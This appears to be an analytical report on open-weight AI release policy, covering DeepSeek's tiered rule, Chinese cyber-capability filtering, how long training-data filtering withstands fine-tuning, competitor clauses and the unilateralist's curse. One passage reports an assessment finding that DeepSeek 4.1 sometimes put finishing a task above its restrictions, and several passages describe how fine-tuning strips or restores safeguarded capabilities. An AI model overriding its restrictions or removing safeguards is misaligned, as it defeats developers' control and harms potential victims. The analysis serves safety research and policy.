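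DeepSeek's policy contains no numerical limits. The company relies on expert judgement to draw its red lines and decide how large a margin is sufficient, and it does not promise to publish the full analysis for its most capable models. An outsider could learn that the committee had found an L3 model safe enough to publish, but not how close the model came to a red line. The levels also depend on other companies' models, so a model could move down a level without becoming any safer.

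The tests without service filters may be too easy to pass as well. Both ChinaTechNews and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe them as a way to reproduce the conditions in which other people will run the model. Neither mentions tests in which DeepSeek first trains the model to be as harmful as possible, as Wei's results suggest a developer should.

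Every permanent member of the committee works for DeepSeek, and the company can change the policy. 刘 doubts that AI companies will strictly keep such commitments once safety conflicts with commercial interests. The European Commission could still act against a DeepSeek model on the European market, but it would be enforcing the EU AI Act rather than the company's promise.

### Chinese models with less hacking ability

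Other Chinese developers have begun to weaken their models' offensive cyber skills before release, or to keep the weights. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, describe what four of them have done:

| Developer | Model | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Flagship model in the latest Qwen series | Released it without weights |
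| Tencent | Hy4, November 2026 | Published the weights after limiting the cybersecurity material used in training |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Removed cyber material from training and announced that it would publish the weights by 4 November |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Reviewed its security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights |

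Alibaba still releases some models with open weights. TechNode reports that it published the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December. Keeping the flagship private also benefits Alibaba commercially, because customers who want the full version have to use a service it controls.

Tencent filtered out material on writing attack code, taking programs apart to study them, and testing networks by breaking into them, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The company kept what it called defensive content. The distinction is awkward because defenders also need to take programs apart and test their own networks.

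Of the four, only Moonshot has quantified the effect of its precautions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The share of failed tasks therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19.0 percent, but the filtered model still completed about nine-tenths as many tasks as the unfiltered one.

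Moonshot said that it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because that frontier includes closed models, a company can keep to this limit and still release the most dangerous downloadable model so far. CAISI had already found in July that Kimi K3 was better at developing attacks than GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the test, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. A stronger successor to such a model would probably be at L2 on DeepSeek's scale.

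Nobody outside Moonshot has verified its figures. Neither Moonshot nor Tencent appears to have published a test of whether the reduction survives further training, and no independent laboratory is known to have run one.

Chinese law may soon require more than this. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would restrict or ban, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The list includes AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" models could also face limits on use abroad. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot keep foreigners from downloading them, so a ban on exporting the model would effectively ban publishing its weights.

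The draft is unlikely to be the only reason for the change. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after the ministry published the list, and it must have removed the material from the training data well before that. Moonshot may have known about the list in advance. It may also have been reacting to the summer's incidents, or to the evaluation that found Kimi K3 willing to help with attacks.

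### Whether filtering the training data lasts

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is attractive because a user who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model from the beginning. When a developer instead trains a finished model to refuse, the knowledge stays in the weights and further training can bring it out again. In published experiments, most safeguards added after the main training have failed within a few dozen steps of further training.

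The best evidence for this comes from a 2025 study of language models and biology. Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dual-use biology removed. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and just as well on unrelated tasks. When the researchers then acted as attackers and trained the models on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (units of text, each about three-quarters of a word).

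The same researchers found that the filtered models could use the relevant information when they supplied it along with the question. Filtering therefore protects less against a user who has a good library or who connects the model to a search engine. The models tested were also hundreds of times smaller than the largest open-weight models of 2026, and a larger model may be able to work out more from what remains in its training data after filtering.

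An experiment on Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, had a much worse result. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025), in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that 50 steps of further training, which took one chip less than an hour, restored the model's ability to predict the sequences of such viruses. The model had some of the relevant knowledge even before this training. The experiment shows that removing data may not remove an ability for long. It does not show that Evo 2 could help someone start an epidemic, because making a virus takes much more than predicting its sequence.

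The two results are compatible. Viruses resemble one another, so a model trained on many of them can fill in the missing ones from a little information. Practical knowledge about weapons consists more of separate facts, which a language model can't deduce as easily.

Hacking is probably closer to the Evo 2 case. It relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. It also gives immediate feedback, as Wei notes, because an attack either works or fails, so a model can more easily improve by practice. Filtering may therefore remain effective longer against biological misuse than against cyberattacks, although the Chinese companies have mostly used it against cyberattacks. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

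### OpenAI, Meta and Mistral

OpenAI used a more demanding test before it published gpt-oss. It assumed that someone would modify the model and tried to find out how harmful the result could be. Its researchers trained gpt-oss to perform as well as possible on harmful biology and cyber tasks, with a web browser for the biology tasks, and compared the modified versions with other models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. It was slightly better than existing open-weight models at some biology tasks, but not substantially better overall. OpenAI had also filtered some dangerous biological and chemical material out of the training data. The company decided the model was safe enough to publish.

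The study is a better guide to a release decision than a test of refusals, because it measures what an attacker could obtain. But its results depend on the effort and skill of OpenAI's staff. Outside experts commented on the method, but OpenAI made the decision itself. Özcan and colleagues object that the comparison with existing models changes as new models come out and that no shared standard supports it. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

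OpenAI has kept the weights of its flagship models, including GPT-6 Astra, private. It has therefore published weights only where it found little added danger, and has not had to apply the test to a model it rates High or Critical.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta describes catastrophic events, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and assesses whether a model would help someone cause them. If the model would give significant help, Meta keeps it inside the company and adds safeguards. If the model would uniquely enable such an event, Meta stops development. Unlike DeepSeek, Meta does not depend on other companies' scores, but it must decide for itself what counts as significant help. Meta had published the weights of its main Llama models, but in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

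Mistral, a French company, withheld the weights of Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025 but published those of the larger Mistral Large 3 that December, so size and ability alone do not determine which models it releases. By late 2025 it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, but it had signed the whole EU Code of Practice. Mistral is therefore less open than DeepSeek about its rules and more exposed to a regulator.

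### Arguments for and against open weights

**Defenders' access.** Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems. DeepSeek adds that defenders can run a model locally. A hospital or ministry may be unwilling to send its code and list of unrepaired flaws to a foreign company's servers, and with open weights it does not have to. It also does not need an invitation, whereas members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing did.

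Attackers have the same advantages. They can run a model where no developer will see them or close their account. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The British and American institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Companies with such networks are the least likely to have staff who could use the model for defence.

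The argument from defence is also stronger for hacking than for biology. Once a model finds a software flaw, much of the repair work is done, and a company can distribute the repair in days. Helping to design a pathogen contributes far less to a vaccine, which takes months to test and produce. DeepSeek sets the same conditions for both areas, but it would have good reason to require a larger margin of safety in biology.

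Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and run experiments that its developer might prefer to avoid. Fangcun AI's recent independent assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 found large safety improvements, but also cases where the model prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Li says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that limited access makes such work harder with closed models. The study of Evo 2 also depended on access to the weights.

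A developer can get much of this benefit without publishing the weights, by transferring them under contract to a few qualified laboratories and waiting for their results. The order matters because a flaw that researchers find after publication stays in every copy already downloaded. The institutes reported Kimi K3's weak safeguards before its release, but Moonshot still published the weights.

**Concentration of power.** If only a few companies hold the best models, those companies decide who can use the models and at what price. Governments can also make them cut off access, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026. No government could cut off access to a model that customers have already downloaded. Open weights also give start-ups, universities and smaller countries something to build on, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge.

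The largest open models spread power less widely than this suggests. A model of 3 trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up 1.5 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, enough to fill 19 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will rent such a model from a cloud company, which can filter requests and close accounts much as a developer can. This restores some control over ordinary users, though not over a government or criminal group that can afford the hardware. Users may also come to depend on a few Chinese developers instead of American ones. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) expect the spread of Chinese open models to reshape global reliance on technology, and warn that the Chinese government's support for them may not continue.

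A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. Waiting therefore has some value whenever the developer expects to learn more about the danger, since it can still publish later. However, defenders and researchers go without the model in the meantime, and waiting has less benefit if a rival is about to publish something similar.

For most models, waiting probably does more harm than a mistaken release would, because few can do serious damage and many people benefit from them. The case for waiting is stronger for a model at DeepSeek's L3 in cyberattacks or biology, because a mistake could do great harm, filtering may not last, and hosted access can give vetted defenders much of what they need. DeepSeek's rule rightly keeps such weights private unless someone can show a margin of safety, but the company both supplies the proof and decides whether to accept it.

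## What developers do when a rival has released the capability, or could

A developer that withholds a model cannot prevent someone else from building and publishing an equivalent. OpenAI faced this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model about 1/2,000 the size of the largest open-weight models of 2026.

### GPT-2 and its replications

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this decision to concern about malicious applications, such as fake news, impersonation and spam.

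OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the next day, quoted this admission and considered how hard the model would be to copy. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which took eight graphics processors a month to train. Many companies and universities could afford a project of that size.

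Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own model of 1.5 billion parameters that June. He planned to publish it but invited people to change his mind, and they did. He came to think someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to get used to caution before then. In an *Addendum* about the model's quality, he conceded that his version was weaker than OpenAI's, but he thought others might use it to make a better one, and that publishing it would undermine his message. Some commentators called his restraint purely symbolic because the model was weak, and suspected attention from well-known researchers had influenced him as much as their arguments had.

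Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy only worked if the model was hard to copy. They had copied it with no previous experience of language modelling, by adapting another group's published code and collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They reasoned that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text. They had also tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators technical questions, but couldn't reach them.

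OpenAI had meanwhile been releasing larger versions in stages, and it published the full model in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, other developers had released larger models since August, but the company kept to its plan to provide a test case of a complete staged release. By then, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was probably never dangerous enough to show which side was right, but the Brown students showed that OpenAI could keep the capability to itself for only about six months.

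### The unilateralist's curse

Leahy and the Brown students had similar models and much the same evidence. Leahy's decision to hold back made little difference once the Brown students had decided to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of situation. The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that the winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else valued the item less.

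Suppose that *n* developers could each release a model that would do more harm than good. All of them care only about the common good, but each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the release acceptable. One developer holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their judgements are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one releases the model is

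1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of developers | Chance of a release if *p* is 1 percent | If *p* is 5 percent | If *p* is 16 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 58% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 83% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 97% |

With ten developers, each would need a *p* of about 0.5 percent to bring the overall risk back down to 5 percent, making each a tenth as likely to make the mistake as a developer acting alone.

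Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from estimation errors. Each agent's estimate of the value of acting is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent acts mistakenly about 16 percent of the time, and at least one of four agents does so about half the time. The harm arises because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased towards release.

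AI developers tend to make the same mistakes because they use many of the same tests, read the same research and hire one another's staff. Suppose that one time in ten a flawed test misleads all ten developers, each of which then has a 50 percent chance of releasing the model, and that otherwise nobody releases it. Each developer's *p* is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one release is about 10 percent, compared with 40 percent if their judgements were independent. When a release does happen, though, about five developers will release the model instead of one.

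Differences between developers can raise the risk. If nine developers each have a 1 percent chance of releasing the capability and the tenth has a 50 percent chance, the chance of a release is 54 percent, and almost all of it comes from the tenth. Developers also react to one another. Joliot-Curie published his fission results in 1939 partly because he expected someone else to do so, and a company that expects a rival to release a capability may bring forward its own release.

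### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways of doing this.

The agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be impractical if they do not know who the others are, or if the evidence is itself the dangerous information.

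An agent can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what it should believe if it were the only one in favour of release. This is similar to a bidder lowering a bid to allow for the winner's curse. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and to 1 with four.

Finally, an agent can keep its opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. If a vote is impossible, each agent can try to predict how it would go. They cite the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA as a case where scientists created a new procedure for deciding together.

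The paper anticipates problems with a vote among AI companies. The vote would leave out developers that chose not to build the capability because they thought it too dangerous, which would tilt the result towards release. It would also leave out the people the model might harm. A company could vote to restrain its rivals while intending to ignore the result itself. Companies that jointly decide what to sell may also face problems under competition law.

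Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle. Many people we now admire acted against the judgement of their peers, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession about the historical record as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies often discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful correction. Commercial AI companies face no such discouragement, since competition mostly rewards them for releasing sooner.

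*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw of collective action in general, and that agents who allow for it largely avoid it. This is correct within the model, but a company that profits from a release has less reason to correct its estimate than the model's altruists do.

### Competitor clauses

Several developers have written rules about what they will do if rivals are less careful. A competitor clause lets a developer relax its own safeguards if a rival has released a comparable capability without similar safeguards.

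OpenAI's clause, in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
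- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has published weights with hardly any safeguards, because almost any filter would be more protective. The second condition is much stricter, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it. OpenAI may have since changed the clause, because it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

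Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It now promises to delay a model only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets them out as follows:

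| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
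| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

In version 3.1, "highly capable" models are those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress by automating research. The commitments to delay therefore do not apply to a model that is dangerous only because it can help someone hack a network or make a weapon.

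Anthropic plans to keep or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what competitors do. These include filters, vetting of users who want exemptions, and controls against theft of the weights. For models that could help make novel weapons, it recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

In a close race where one rival has weak safeguards, Anthropic has not promised to delay even a highly capable model. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026), and it used that freedom in November, when it postponed its next training run.

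Anthropic's main argument for the change is that total risk depends on all developers. It says that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

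Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, maintains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the commitments were a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* still called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change.

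The critic's argument is stronger. The right to amend a promise is different from a promise that applies only when rivals behave in a certain way. Anthropic would have had to change its old policy publicly before going ahead without adequate safeguards, but the new policy may let it do so without any change.

The dispute continued into the autumn. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of actions that he thinks conflict with Anthropic's reputation for caution. The list includes the new policy and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, such as delaying Mythos.

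Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company says that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others follow similar rules. It does not specify how many others must do so or promise to announce a change.

Meta's framework from the same month has no comparable clause, but its strictest threshold can have a similar effect because it applies to models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Once a rival's model can enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model may no longer meet that threshold. Meta could then continue developing the model, though it might still keep it inside the company.

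If every developer made only conditional promises, each could wait for the others to become safer first. OpenAI's leaders want shared standards for this reason. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, they wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They argued that common rules would keep a company that took more precautions from falling behind.

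### Adding up small risks

Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from tools people already have. The Brown students used the same reasoning when they published their copy of GPT-2. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, withholding a second one protects no one. It also deprives honest users of a product and may let a less careful company take the market.

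This reply is sound when the two models are equivalent, but often they are not. The rival may run its model only on its own servers, with filters that stop most misuse, and can still withdraw it. The rival's model may also be less reliable, or need hardware few people can afford. A developer that publishes the weights of a similar but cheaper model adds a good deal to the risk, even if the two models get the same test score.

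Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose 200 people want to carry out a serious cyberattack and can do so with existing tools. Ten developers then release models, one after another, and each model enables another 20 people. The first release increases the total by 10 percent, from 200 to 220. The tenth increases it by only about 5 percent, from 380 to 400. Each developer can truthfully describe its contribution as small, but together they have doubled the number of potential attackers. The later releases look safer than the earlier ones because each developer compares its model's effect with a total that previous releases have already raised.

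The total depends on how much the groups overlap. If all ten models enable the same 20 people, there are 220 attackers, and the last nine releases added little. A developer therefore needs to know whether its model would help new people, which it cannot learn by comparing test scores. For instance, the model might help new people because it works in a language that earlier models handled badly.

One solution is to measure every release against the same fixed baseline and limit the combined increase. With a baseline of 200 and a limit of 20 percent, the first two releases would be acceptable and the third would not. OpenAI partly does this by comparing dangers with the tools of 2021 when it decides which to track. But a fixed limit requires someone to add up the increases across companies, and it favours whoever releases first. The argument that Russia already used worse cluster munitions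 in Ukraine overlooked the combined increase, since each new shell still added duds.

### Standards that follow the best open model

DeepSeek's rule has three levels, which depend on how a model compares with its competitors. ChinaTechNews reports that the comparison is with the strongest downloadable model "available at the time", so the standard becomes looser for everyone else whenever a rival publishes a stronger one.

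Suppose that two developers, A and B, both follow DeepSeek's rule, and that their models get these invented scores on a test of hacking:

| Month | Model proposed for release | Best open model so far | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A's model, 20 | 17 | 28 | L2 |
| April | B's model, 24 | 20 | 30 | L2 |
| July | A's model, 28 | 24 | 32 | L2 |
| October | B's model, 27 | 28 | 35 | L1 |

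In January, a model scoring 28 would have been at L3, and its developer could have published the weights only with a documented margin of safety. By July, the closed models have improved and the same score is at L2. By October, a model scoring 27 needs only an ordinary safety assessment. Neither developer has broken the rule or published a model at L3.

DeepSeek's red lines limit this drift at L2 and L3, because they do not depend on what competitors have released. But DeepSeek does not require the red-line analysis at L1. If a careless rival publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek could approve a slightly weaker one without checking whether it crosses the line too. It could prevent this by requiring the analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, however many similar models people can already download.

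There is a case for some loosening, because a fixed standard would eventually stop a company from publishing models that everyone else had offered for years, with no benefit to safety. But the standard should loosen only after someone has checked that the rival's model is as easy to obtain and misuse as the company's own would be.

### How long withholding lasts

The time that a developer gains by withholding a model depends on how quickly others can match it. The recent estimates measure somewhat different things:

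| Source | Date | Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research organisation | May 2026 | Open-weight models and the best closed ones | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Open-weight models and the best closed ones on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Amodei, as reported by Mathur | November 2026 | Chinese and American models | Generally 6 to 12 months |

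Amodei's figure is longer partly because he compared countries. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese companies also keep some of their best models closed. A longer lead also supports his case for slowing down. The institute's estimate is the most relevant to hacking, and is close to the six months between GPT-2's announcement and the Brown students' copy.

These are average gaps between models, so they do not give the date on which a particular ability will become public. Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would have put an open equivalent between August and November. But a developer that catches up may not publish, and Moonshot and Tencent have since tried to reduce their models' hacking skills before releasing the weights. American rivals are a more immediate concern because they are closer behind.

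A developer can probably lengthen the gap before competitors catch up somewhat by keeping a model entirely private. Once customers can use a hosted model, competitors can collect its answers and train their own models on them. They can also learn from the announcement alone that the capability is possible, much as Flerov learned something about the American bomb project when American physicists stopped publishing on fission.

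### What defenders can do in the meantime

For software, a few months are useful if defenders get access to the model at the start. Installing the repairs usually takes longer than making them. Suppose that a company needs one month to produce a repair, and that half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it in each month after that. The gap then makes a considerable difference:

| Time before attackers have a similar model | Machines still vulnerable |
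|---|---|
| 4 months | 12.5% |
| 7 months | 1.6% |
| 12 months | 0.05% |

Real systems would do worse than this, because some machines never receive updates. Their owners may have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet. Early access also does not help with flaws that the first model misses and a later one finds.

Large companies can replace software from outside suppliers as well as install fixes for it. Mathur reports that Anthropic is doing this with components of its own, which Claude is helping to write. This leaves attackers fewer suppliers to get in through, but few other organisations have the staff to do it.

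For biology, defenders should probably spend the time on detection and on making materials harder to obtain, because a vaccine takes too long. DNA suppliers can improve their screening of orders, and health authorities can prepare to recognise an unusual outbreak. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying ways someone could use a model to make a novel weapon, and to share recommendations for early detection and response with policymakers. Governments would still have to act on those recommendations, and they can be slow to do so. American guidance on DNA screening, for example, was late.
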